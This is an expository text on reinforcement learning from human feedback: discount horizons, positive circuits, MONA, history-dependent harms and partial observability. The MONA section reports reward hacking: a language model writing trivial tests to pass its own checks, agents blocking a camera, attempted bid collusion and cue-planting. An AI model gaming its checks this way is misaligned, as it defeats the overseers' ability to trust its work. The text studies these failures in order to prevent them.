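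VI-TAMER uses the same keys and the same kind of rating model, but it treats the predicted ratings as rewards and computes a value function from them by value iteration (the "VI" in its name), which repeats the backup over every state. The designer can then set γ anywhere from 0 to 1. Knox and Stone introduced VI-TAMER in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) to find out which horizon suits human ratings. They had noticed that earlier systems taught by people used unusually short horizons. Values of γ below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward function, but several of these systems used 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight.

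Knox and Stone's mountain car experiment comes closest to changing only the horizon. In this standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents to do this. Knox and Stone froze the 19 models of those people's ratings and had a new agent learn from each model at 15 values of γ.

With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. This score means the car had not reached the top of the hill when the run timed out after 400 steps. Scores were far better at low values of γ. Yet under every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per run than the agent with γ = 0. The far-sighted agents had learned to maximise the ratings, but driving to the top did not maximise them.

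The 19 people had been rating a short-sighted agent and might have rated a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents already using the γ being tested. They recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the session ended after the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After discarding unusable sessions, Knox and Stone had 42 trainers, with 7 to 10 for each setting.

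Success fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the water all five times much more often than agents with γ = 1, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily have been due to chance.

### Why a far-sighted agent circles for praise

Most people praise more than they punish when they train an agent. Knox and Stone reexamined two earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, including several whose agents had learned almost nothing.

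Suppose a robot that walks in a small circle earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If the trainer gives +10 for stepping into the water, that step is worth only 10 because it ends the run. When the robot is one step from the water, turning away therefore maximizes its discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth only 5, so the robot steps in.

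Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 rating models from the grid experiment. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created one.

Trainers tried to adapt their feedback. All of them gave more praise than punishment when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment when γ was 0.99 or higher. One trainer whose agent had a γ of 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key.

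A trainer who knows the algorithm can punish more from the start. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tested a TAMER agent that planned ahead on a similar grid in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*. One of the researchers did all the training, ten times at each of four values of γ up to 0.99, each time until the agent had an optimal policy. Between 75% and 82% of the feedback was negative. One expert is weak evidence about ordinary users, but the result suggests that circling comes from the habit of praising, and that step ratings can train a far-sighted agent if the trainer praises less.

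Punishing every step does not always work. If a run can also end in failure, and failure is closer than the goal, the agent may head for failure to stop losing points. The agent in the four-state chain did the same when the penalty for the unsafe state was too small.

Knox and Stone had more success with a continuing version of the task. When the robot reached the water, it was moved back to the start, and the ratings from its next attempt counted towards the value of the previous one, so reaching the water no longer put an end to praise. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, so a generous trainer does no harm. With 107 trainers, success rates were similar at every γ below 1, and highest at 0.99.

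The far-sighted agents also seemed to have learned more about the goal. Agents that had reached the water five times were tested from 10 cells off the best route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from every cell. When the best route was blocked just before the water, 9 of the 19 found another way, as did one agent with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 1, but none with γ below 0.9. Some of the difference may reflect which cells the agents had visited during training. Still, a far-sighted agent can work out a new route from a high rating at the goal, whereas a short-sighted one needs a good rating for every step it might take.

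This success depended on the world being very small. VI-TAMER updated each of the 30 states about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a large problem. When Knox and Stone replaced it with a version that planned only along paths from the robot's current position, the robot took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that nearby cells where the robot had already received praise came to look better than distant cells whose values were still zero. They recommended short horizons for practical systems of the time and long ones for research.

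### The meaning of a label decides the right horizon

A person who praises a move has often already thought about where it leads, so the label reflects the consequences they expect. A learner that adds up these labels over future steps counts the same consequences more than once.

If the turn into the three-step corridor earns +80 instead of +1 and γ = 0.9, the −100 at the end counts as −72.9 at the fork, so the branch is worth +7.1 and the agent should take it. A judge who forecasts correctly labels the turn +7.1 and the three corridor steps −81, −90 and −100. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the +7.1 and takes the branch. An agent with γ = 0.9 that treats these forecasts as rewards wrongly avoids the branch, because it counts the loss four times and gets a discounted sum of −211.6.

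The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If the labels are plain rewards, +1 for the turn and −100 at the end of the corridor, a TAMER agent takes the turn however short the corridor is, because its objective ignores later rewards. TAMER therefore works only if the labels already account for later consequences.

Experiments can partly show what people mean by a rating. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones, by rating every move from −50 to +50. The dog followed a script. In the first two runs it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it took the same passable detour for every group.

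On the first move of that third run, the average rating was +9.8 from people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the passable dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched the good dog. All three groups saw the same move from the same position, so they were rating the dog against its usual behaviour. A fixed table of rewards for states and actions cannot represent such ratings.

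MacGlashan and colleagues interpret them as estimates of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the value of the state, both assuming the agent otherwise behaves as it does now. The advantage changes as the agent learns. For example, the second-best action has a positive advantage while the agent usually picks the worst action, and a negative advantage once it usually picks the best. An action's advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent comes to take it every time, which fits the observation that trainers gradually stop praising.

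MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly to make the action more or less likely. Many standard algorithms learn a value function to estimate the advantage, but COACH gets the estimate from the person, so the foresight in Q comes from the person too. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. They also report that TAMER once unlearned a behaviour because it could not handle a trainer gradually giving less praise.

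In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) looked for one algorithm that could learn from plain rewards, verdicts of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, or advantages, because a designer may not know in advance which kind of label a person will give. They found that the original COACH behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1 when it learns from plain rewards, so it can choose badly in a task where γ should be lower. Their variant weights the feedback at step t by γᵗ and credits it to all the earlier actions in the run.

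With plain rewards, the labels add up to the ordinary discounted return. With advantages, the later labels average out to zero, because an agent on average does as well as its own usual behaviour. Adding them makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the proof compares policies over a run that never ends, in which the best policy earns a 1 on every step. If the run stopped at the goal, an agent could keep stepping back for a 0 and forward for a 1 indefinitely, which would be another positive circuit.

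The same horizon can therefore be right for one kind of label and wrong for another:

| What the step label records | γ = 0 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at that step | Ignores any loss that comes later | Weighs later losses through the value function |
| The judge's forecast of everything that follows | Acts on the forecast | Counts the same consequences several times |
| Praise for a right move | Follows the trainer step by step | May circle for praise if the run ends at the goal |
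| Improvement on the agent's usual behaviour | Follows the trainer's corrections | Works if the judge updates the ratings as the agent changes |

### MONA and the one-step horizon

Knox and Stone shortened the horizon to get better performance. The Google DeepMind team behind *MONA* shortened it for safety. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

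rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. There is no term for the agent's own future rewards, so the horizon is one step.

At the original fork, with a three-step corridor and γ = 0.9, rᴵ for the risky turn is +1. An overseer who knows about the corridor sets rᴬ to −72.9. The total is −71.9, the same value the backup produced, so the agent refuses the turn without looking ahead. The paper proves more generally that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy, the one-step agent's policy is optimal for the whole task. If the approval equals the expected value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

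MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For an agent with a long horizon, the later reward raises the value of preparing such a hack, but an agent with a one-step horizon gains nothing from preparing it.

In the test-driven development experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, and a second copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. This reward had ten times the weight of the score for the tests. The team trained one set of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same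 rewards for both. The score for the tests served as the approval in MONA.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent called the sorting function. Over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests that they had never seen.

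The first score gave the agent no reason to prefer trivial tests to demanding ones, but the agent learned to write trivial tests because they raised its reward on the next step. This contradicts the idea that step rewards make a learner short-sighted. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and a penalty for long programs made the shortcut more attractive. However, the MONA agents had the same prompt and penalty, and they explored the cheating strategies without adopting them.

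To test runs longer than two steps, the team used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The run is meant to end after the first box, when the camera detects it going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box adds +1, and even using all 50 available steps loses only 0.5, so an agent that plans far enough ahead gets more reward by cheating.

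The team simulated approval by computing the value function of an agent that behaves as intended, then varied the horizon from one step to the whole run, using a hard cut-off. With accurate approval, the one-step agent put one box in the hole and stopped. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. When the team added random noise to the approval, short-horizon agents often failed at the task, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with an intermediate horizon did well without cheating. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, a designer would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

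To test whether MONA merely keeps agents from discovering the hack, the team started training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training removed this behavior, so the short horizon works by changing the agent's incentives.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will find a long-term strategy. In an auction game, the team expected far-sighted agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but always returned to ordinary bidding. The team suspects problems with the training set-up. A longer horizon can even lower the total reward. In a small example the team constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead finishes with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that ends with −91.

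### Foresight from the optimiser and foresight from the judge

Foresight can come from the optimiser, which carries later rewards back through a value function, or from a judge whose labels include a forecast. A far-sighted optimiser doesn't need the forecast, and it can find strategies that no judge would have thought of. The same ability also causes its failures, because it maximises the total of the labels even when that means going in circles to collect praise, writing worthless tests or blocking a camera.

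Relying on a judge's foresight limits the agent to plans whose value the judge can see. The DeepMind team gives the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a mistake, and approval from a human judge would probably never have taught it. In Go, giving up such moves would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a plan the judge can't understand may be brilliant or may exploit an error, and the judge can't tell which. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could usually still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

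The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, which the team expects to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. In both, the overseer doesn't look at what actually happens next. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the run finish, observes the rewards and computes the approval from them, which makes the agent an ordinary far-sighted one again. In a third experiment, on loan decisions, the team based approval on how a fixed model completed the task. The agent learned to plant cues for that model, so multi-step hacking returned.

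A one-step horizon also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The agent also has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. A designer can make each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, but steps may have to be smaller for more capable agents.

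For delayed hazards, the overseer's ignorance matters most. If the overseer doesn't know that the corridor is a trap, the approval for the risky turn is 0 and the agent takes the +1. An ordinary learner with a long enough horizon would stop after enough losses. The MONA agent would keep turning into the corridor until the overseer noticed the losses and changed the label, because the −100 always arrives on a later step. That correction would be based on outcomes, which the method tries to keep out of the approval.

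## Which harms depend on the history and not on the current state?

Some harms depend on what happened earlier. Dong and colleagues give the example of a gas mask that fails after five minutes. A ban on entering the gassed area can be checked from the agent's current state, but a five-minute limit depends on how long the agent has already been inside. If the state records only the agent's position, the harm is non-Markovian. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because the agent has no record of its time in the gas.

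### Five minutes in the gas

Suppose each step lasts one minute and the state is the agent's position. Each run begins at one of two doors, chosen at random, and ends when the agent leaves through an exit beside a valve. The agent reaches the valve after one minute in the gas from the near door, or five minutes from the far door. It can then leave immediately for a reward of 0, or spend one more minute closing the valve, earn +10 and then leave. A sixth minute in the gas makes the mask fail, which is a loss of 100. The agent should therefore close the valve if it came from the near door and leave immediately if it came from the far door.

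The designer tries to teach this with a penalty c for closing the valve. The value of closing it is

Q(valve, close) = 10 − c + γV(exit),

where V(exit) is 0 because the run is over. Nothing in this formula depends on the door. If c is below 10, the agent closes the valve in both cases, and if c is above 10, it leaves in both cases. Changing γ makes no difference, and it still wouldn't if the run continued after the exit, because the next position would be the same for both histories. A penalty for starting at the far door doesn't help either, since the agent has already paid it by the time it reaches the valve.

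| What the agent learns from | After one minute in the gas | After five minutes in the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Position, with c below 10 | Closes the valve | Closes the valve, and the mask fails |
| Position, with c above 10 | Leaves, and loses the +10 | Leaves |
| Position and minutes in the gas, with a penalty of 100 for the sixth minute | Closes the valve | Leaves |

The designer could instead let the agent experience the real loss of 100 whenever the mask fails. An agent that knows only its position then learns an average over both histories. If half the runs start at the far door, closing the valve is worth 10 − 50 = −40 on average, so the agent always leaves. If only 5% of runs start there, closing the valve is worth 10 − 5 = +5 on average, so the agent always closes it, and its mask fails in every run that starts at the far door.

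A cost limit can track exposure exactly if the designer charges a cost of 1 for each minute in the gas, but the standard formulation, as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits only the expected total. If half the runs start from each door, an agent that always closes the valve spends two minutes in the gas in half its runs and six in the other half. The average is four, so the agent satisfies a limit of five but breaks the rule in half its runs. A stricter limit wouldn't fix this, because the right behaviour averages 3.5 minutes and so does its opposite, leaving after one minute and closing the valve after five.

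The designer can fix this by adding an exposure counter to the state. Each state is then a pair, such as (valve, 1) or (valve, 5), and any step that takes the counter from 5 to 6 incurs a penalty of 100. Closing the valve is worth +10 in (valve, 1) and 10 − 100 = −90 in (valve, 5), so even an agent with γ = 0 makes the right choice at the valve.

The planning horizon still matters for earlier decisions. Suppose the agent can fetch a tool three minutes' walk from the exit. If it reaches the tool with the counter at two minutes, it gets out in time. If the counter is at three, the state is irrecoverable because the agent's mask will fail on the third step of the way back. With γ = 0.9, the backup gives that state a value of −100 × 0.9² = −81, which the agent can use to avoid going in too late. This is possible because the state includes the counter, but an agent with γ = 0 would ignore the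 future penalty.

A label on the whole run, or a step label from a judge who has watched the run so far, would also distinguish the two cases at the valve, because either label can take into account the history missing from the current state. But an agent that acts on position alone has to do the same thing at the valve in both runs, even if it is told that one was "safe" and the other "unsafe".

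The designer could replace the counter with a gauge that shows how much of the mask's filter is left. The gas case involves a forgotten past rather than a hidden present hazard.

### What the extra memory costs

A reward machine is a standard way to add this kind of memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as a set of machine states, a starting state, a rule that updates the machine's own state after each step in the environment, and a rule that determines the reward from that change of state. For the gas, the machine states are the counts from 0 to 5 and "failed", and the penalty comes with the change from 5 to "failed".

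Tracking history takes little computation when the designer knows what to count. Combining 100 positions with seven machine states gives 700 states. A rule about order, such as a ban on touching lava after walking through water, only requires recording whether the agent has touched water.

Rules about a moving window need more memory than a simple count. Suppose an agent may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps, or three steps, outside a safe zone. The agent has to know when each step outside will drop out of the window. A record of "inside" or "outside" for 20 steps has just over a million possible patterns, although only 1,351 of them are within the limit.

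If nobody knows which feature of the history matters, the designer could keep all of it. But with 100 positions, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of length 20, so an agent would almost never see the same history twice and could not learn a separate value for each. This is one reason Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards based on unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning.

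A shorter summary of the history risks leaving out what the harm depends on. After a few mask failures, an engineer might suspect the total time in the gas, the time since the last breath of clean air, or how hard the agent was working. Each of these needs a different counter. Labelled runs can help decide between them, but only if they include cases where the explanations predict different outcomes.

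### Learning what to remember

Low and Kumar train a neural network to build the memory of past events that the current state lacks. The training data are runs and parts of runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. A run is safe only if every part is safe.

The network reads a run one step at a time. At step t, it receives the state sₜ, the action aₜ and a vector hₜ, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. It outputs the probability that the step is safe and updates the summary. The probability that the whole run is safe is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

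log P(run is safe) = Σ log P(step t is safe | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

Training pushes this sum towards 0 for safe runs and far below 0 for unsafe ones. A single very bad step is enough to make the whole run unsafe.

Each term in the sum is effectively a step penalty on an enlarged state that combines s and h. In the gas example, h could come to encode something like the exposure count, and the network could then score closing the valve near 0 after one minute and far below 0 after five. The learning algorithm, SafeSAC-H, uses these scores in the usual way, learning one value function for reward and another for safety. The policy also takes h as input, so its actions can depend on the history. The method therefore converts trajectory labels into step penalties, which it uses with a long horizon.

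Low and Kumar tested it on nine simulated tasks. In three, a robot (a walker, a hopper or a cheetah) had to move forward quickly while keeping a moving average of its speed below a threshold. In four more, a ball or a car had to run forward or in circles without spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone, and the running tasks also had a speed limit. A navigation task was closest to the gas example. Its agent could spend only one step of the entire run in a danger zone. In the last task, a controller had to keep a server room from being too hot for two steps in a row.

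For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs from an agent that was learning without any safety rule, and labelled them with a script. The trained network classified runs with about 97–99% accuracy. The target was for 90% of the agent's runs to obey the rule. They report that SafeSAC-H learned safe policies with good returns, while an unconstrained agent got higher returns but broke the rules. They measured safety with the actual rule rather than the network's prediction, which matters because a policy trained on the network's scores can exploit its mistakes.

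They also trained a version whose policy and value functions did not receive h as an input. The full method did better on the walker, the hopper and the circling car, but the version without h still performed decently on almost all the tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that it learned which current states tend to go with safe or unsafe histories. For example, a robot that is moving slowly now has probably been moving slowly for a while. These tasks are therefore a fairly mild test of memory compared with the valve, where the position gives no such clue.

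The method for weighing safety against reward seems to have mattered more than whether the agent could see the history. When Low and Kumar calculated that weight differently, the agent missed the 90% target in all seven robot, ball and car tasks, even though it could see the history.

The labels also came from a script that already contained the rule, so in these tasks a programmer could have written the counter directly. The experiment stands in for cases where people recognise an unsafe run but can't write down what made it unsafe. People would supply far fewer labels and make more mistakes. *TraCeS* (2025) also learns per-step penalties from trajectory labels and emphasises sparse feedback.

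### Safety rules in ordinary language

Sometimes people can state the rules but don't want to program a new counter for each one. Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules of four types. Quantitative rules limit how often an agent may touch something. Sequential rules forbid doing one thing after having done another, such as driving after drinking. Mathematical rules give the agent a stock of health points that it loses at different rates on different surfaces. Relational rules require it to keep a certain distance from a hazard.

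Not all of these rules depend on the history, though all are called trajectory-level. If the state includes the positions of the agent and the hazard, an ordinary step penalty can enforce a minimum distance between them. The health rules depend on the history only through the number of points left. The difficulty is handling many differently worded rules with one system.

The first part of their system encodes a run and a written rule as lists of numbers, and learns to place a run's encoding close to that of any rule the run breaks. The system reports a violation when the current run's encoding gets close enough to the rule's. The second part spreads the predicted penalty for a violation over the steps that led to it. The policy also receives the encoded history, because an agent can learn little from a penalty for its ninth touch of lava if it cannot distinguish that touch from the first.

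The first part predicted violations with 98% accuracy. It found 98% of the real violations, but 19% of its alarms were false.

Dong and colleagues then trained agents in a grid world and a robot navigation task. In both, any violation ended the run. Some agents received the true cost, which was 1 at the moment of the violation and 0 before it, and others received the predicted costs. The agents that received predicted costs had violation rates up to four times lower and earned similar rewards.

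The second part of the system explains why an imperfect prediction of the cost worked better than the true cost. Without that part, the agents did about as well as those given the true cost. The advantage came from easier credit assignment, since the predicted costs arrived earlier. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, the system assigned almost no cost to ordinary floor and a higher cost to lava. It assigned the eighth touch, which was still allowed, a higher cost than any earlier step. This label is forward-looking because it reflects how close the agent is to breaking the rule.

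The system also worked in a new grid world with a wall of lava, without further training of its cost predictor. There, agents that learned from its predictions broke the rules about as rarely as agents given the true cost. But a program had generated the training descriptions from templates, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the system would understand rules that people phrase freely.

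### Tasks that step rewards cannot express

In the valve example, a step penalty fails because the state leaves something out. Abel and colleagues study this problem in general. They keep the state description fixed and define a task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
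- a ranking of trajectories, which may also be incomplete

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, or a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In its main example, the agent visits two states one after the other and must take each of two actions exactly once.

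Suppose, for instance, that a patient needs drug A and drug B on the same day, one in the morning and one in the evening, in either order. Giving the same drug twice is an overdose. If r₁ is the reward for the morning choice and r₂ the reward for the evening choice, the rewards have to satisfy two conditions:

r₁(A) + γr₂(B) > r₁(A) + γr₂(A)

r₁(B) + γr₂(A) > r₁(B) + γr₂(B)

The first condition requires r₂(B) to be greater than r₂(A), and the second requires the reverse, so no rewards can satisfy both. As in the gas example, the problem is that the state doesn't record what happened earlier. If the evening state records which drug the patient had in the morning, a penalty for repeating it solves the problem. A score for the whole day also works.

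Such tasks are not rare, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A designer can use it to check whether the state needs more memory, but only if they know how the environment works and can specify the task precisely.

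In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, three families of tasks that people might want. They ask when a reward function can rank all policies correctly, not only make the right one optimal, because training rarely finds the best policy in practice.

One example of a risk-sensitive task is a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the certain 5. One way to model this caution is to score a run by the square root of its total reward. The certain option scores about 2.24, and the gamble averages about 1.66.

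Now suppose the agent has already earned 100 points. The certain option scores √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble averages about 10.27, so the agent should take the gamble. The right choice depends on the running total, which the state doesn't include. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The square root is nonlinear, so no Markov reward function on the original state can reproduce it for every trajectory.

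A trajectory score can express this kind of caution directly, and step rewards can too if the state includes the running total. With γ = 1, the designer gives the agent a reward of √(new total) − √(old total) at each step. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total minus the square root of the starting total.

### Tasks that trajectory scores cannot express either

Other tasks in the two papers cannot be specified even by scoring every run without error. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the task is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Neither a Markov reward function nor an expected score over runs can make this the only optimal policy.

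To see why, suppose that a run is a single move and that each of the three moves has a fixed score. An agent that chooses at random gets an average of the three scores, weighted by how often it plays each move, and this can't be higher than the highest score. If playing all three equally often is optimal, the scores must all be the same, so always playing rock is just as good.

The same argument applies to longer runs. An agent that makes random choices could draw them all in advance, which amounts to picking one deterministic policy at random. Its expected score is the average of those policies' expected scores, weighted by the chance of picking each. At least one of them does at least as well as the average, so if a best policy exists, some deterministic policy is among the best.

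The plans in this argument can depend on the whole history. An agent without memory may still benefit from randomness. Suppose an agent has to leave the gas after exactly five minutes but observes only its position. Without randomness, it leaves after one minute or never. If it leaves with a probability of 20% after each minute, it leaves on time in about 8% of runs. With a counter, it can leave on time in every run without randomness.

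Some multi-objective tasks also require randomness. Suppose each run consists of a single delivery to one of two towns, and the aim is to maximize the smaller of the two towns' average deliveries. An agent that always serves the same town scores 0, since the other gets nothing. An agent that picks a town at random with equal probability scores 0.5, the best possible score. No score for a single delivery can make this the only best policy, for the same reason as with rock, paper and scissors. If each run contained many deliveries and the aim was to balance the totals within it, a trajectory score could express that aim, and so could step rewards with running totals in the state.

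The earlier case of allowing a risky action exactly 10% of the time is similar. Trajectory labels don't help there, but a limit on the expected total cost does, and step costs are enough to enforce it. In rock, paper, scissors, the designer could give all three moves the same reward and add the bonus for random choices that many training algorithms already use. Choosing each move with equal probability is the only optimal policy under this reward, because the bonus depends on the agent's probabilities and not just on the move it makes.

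One of Abel and colleagues' examples is impossible for a simpler reason. Its two policies differ only in what they would do in a state the agent can never reach. They produce the same runs, so no score for a run can rank one above the other.

Modal tasks are another exception. They concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They prove that an ordinary reward function can express any modal task in one known environment. Except in trivial cases, though, no single reward function expresses the task in every environment.

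Trajectory scores have the same problem. Suppose a robot walks through three identical rooms in each of two buildings and never turns back, but in one building a door locks behind it. The recorded positions and actions are identical, so a score based on them must be the same for both runs, although the robot could have returned in only one. A judge who knows about the lock can mark the run with the locked door as unsafe, but could just as well penalize the step through the door.

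Skalse and Abate outline a method that would let the agent work this out for itself. The agent learns a second value function, with γ close to 1, for a separate task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the starting state. It then receives its normal reward only to the extent that this second value is above 0, so it gets no reward for entering a state from which it cannot return. They leave building and testing the method to future work.

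## What changes when the agent or the labeller cannot see the hazard?

Under partial observability, the agent or the labeller sees only part of the true state. For example, a record of a robot's positions and actions doesn't show whether the door behind the robot is locked. An agent that can't see a hazard needs memory or a better sensor, and changing the unit of feedback won't help. A labeller who can't see the hazard needs more evidence, which may only arrive later in the run.

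### Two corridors that look alike

Suppose an agent reaches the entrance to a corridor. In half of its runs the corridor is harmless, and in the other half the last step carries a penalty of 100. The two cases look the same from the entrance. The agent can walk in or take a detour with a penalty of 30. For simplicity, let γ = 1.

A value function over the current view gives both corridors the same value, so entering is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50. The agent therefore always takes the detour. A longer planning horizon makes no difference, because the −50 already includes the full loss. As at the valve, better labels don't help either, whether they cover steps or whole runs, because the agent averages them over two cases it can't tell apart.

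A lamp a few steps before the entrance now shows red for the dangerous corridor and green for the harmless one, and it is right 90% of the time. If the agent remembers the colour, entering is worth −10 after green and −90 after red, so the agent enters after green and takes the detour after red.

| What the agent uses | Value of entering | Average result per run |
|---|---|---|
| The current view | −50 | −30 |
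| The current view and the remembered lamp | −10 after green, −90 after red | −20 |
| The true corridor | 0 or −100 | −15 |

In the gas example, the agent could count its minutes exactly. Here, the lamp is only evidence about the corridor, so the agent has to track a probability.

### Belief states

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible true states. The agent updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation. It starts at 50% for the dangerous corridor, and a red lamp raises this to

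(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If a second, independent lamp is also red, the probability rises to about 98.8%. If the second lamp is green, the two signals cancel and it returns to 50%. An agent that remembered only the latest lamp would estimate the probability at 10% and walk in.

The classic treatment is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They explain that a correctly computed belief state already contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state. Beliefs are therefore Markov even when observations aren't, and the backup works on them as it does on ordinary states. The immediate reward for an action becomes an average over the true states s, weighted by the belief b:

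ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent does not earn reward merely for believing it is safe, as long as its model of the world and its sensors is correct, because its belief then matches the true frequencies. But if the lamp is right only 60% of the time and the agent trusts it at 90%, the agent still enters after green, even though the true value of entering is then −40. It loses 35 per run on average, which is worse than ignoring the lamp and always taking the detour.

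In their best-known example, which has a penalty the same size as the corridor's, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, +10 for opening the other and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After the agent hears the tiger once, opening the other door still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent listens again. In the long-run version, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required margin rises to five.

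The agent loses a point each time it listens. It listens anyway because the value function over beliefs factors the possible later −100 penalty into the decision whether to gather more information. Step rewards can therefore teach an agent to investigate a hazard that it can't see.

Exact beliefs are hard to compute with. Even two true states allow infinitely many beliefs, and Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general limit on how much memory the best policy needs. In larger problems, a network that learns its own summary of the past, like the one Low and Kumar trained, can replace an exact belief. But no summary can help if the history contains no clue about the hazard. Without the lamp, the agent's belief stays at 50% however much it remembers.

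### A defect that nobody could see at the time

The labeller may be the one who can't see the hazard. Suppose a robot can weld pipes on a fast or a slow setting. The fast setting leaves a crack inside 20% of welds and the slow one inside 1%, but the surface looks perfect either way. A cracked weld leaks 200 steps later, which carries a penalty of 100. Someone who labels each weld as the robot finishes it has no reason to prefer one setting, and if the fast one also saves a little time, the robot will learn to use it.

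A verdict on the whole run, given after the leak, includes information that this labeller lacked. Over many runs with one weld each, the verdicts show that fast welds are more dangerous. The added information comes from observing the pipe later, and step labels can include it too. The designer can assign a loss of 100 to the step where the pipe leaks, or an inspector can cut the pipe open, find the crack and go back to label the weld. Either way, the expected loss is 20 for a fast weld and 1 for a slow one.

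If a run contains 50 welds, the inspector's delayed label is more informative than the verdict "leaked", which doesn't identify the weld that failed. But if nobody can trace the leak, the labeller can only copy the verdict onto all 50 steps, which adds no information for that run. A delayed step label is therefore at least as informative as a trajectory label, and more informative when someone can work out which step was at fault.

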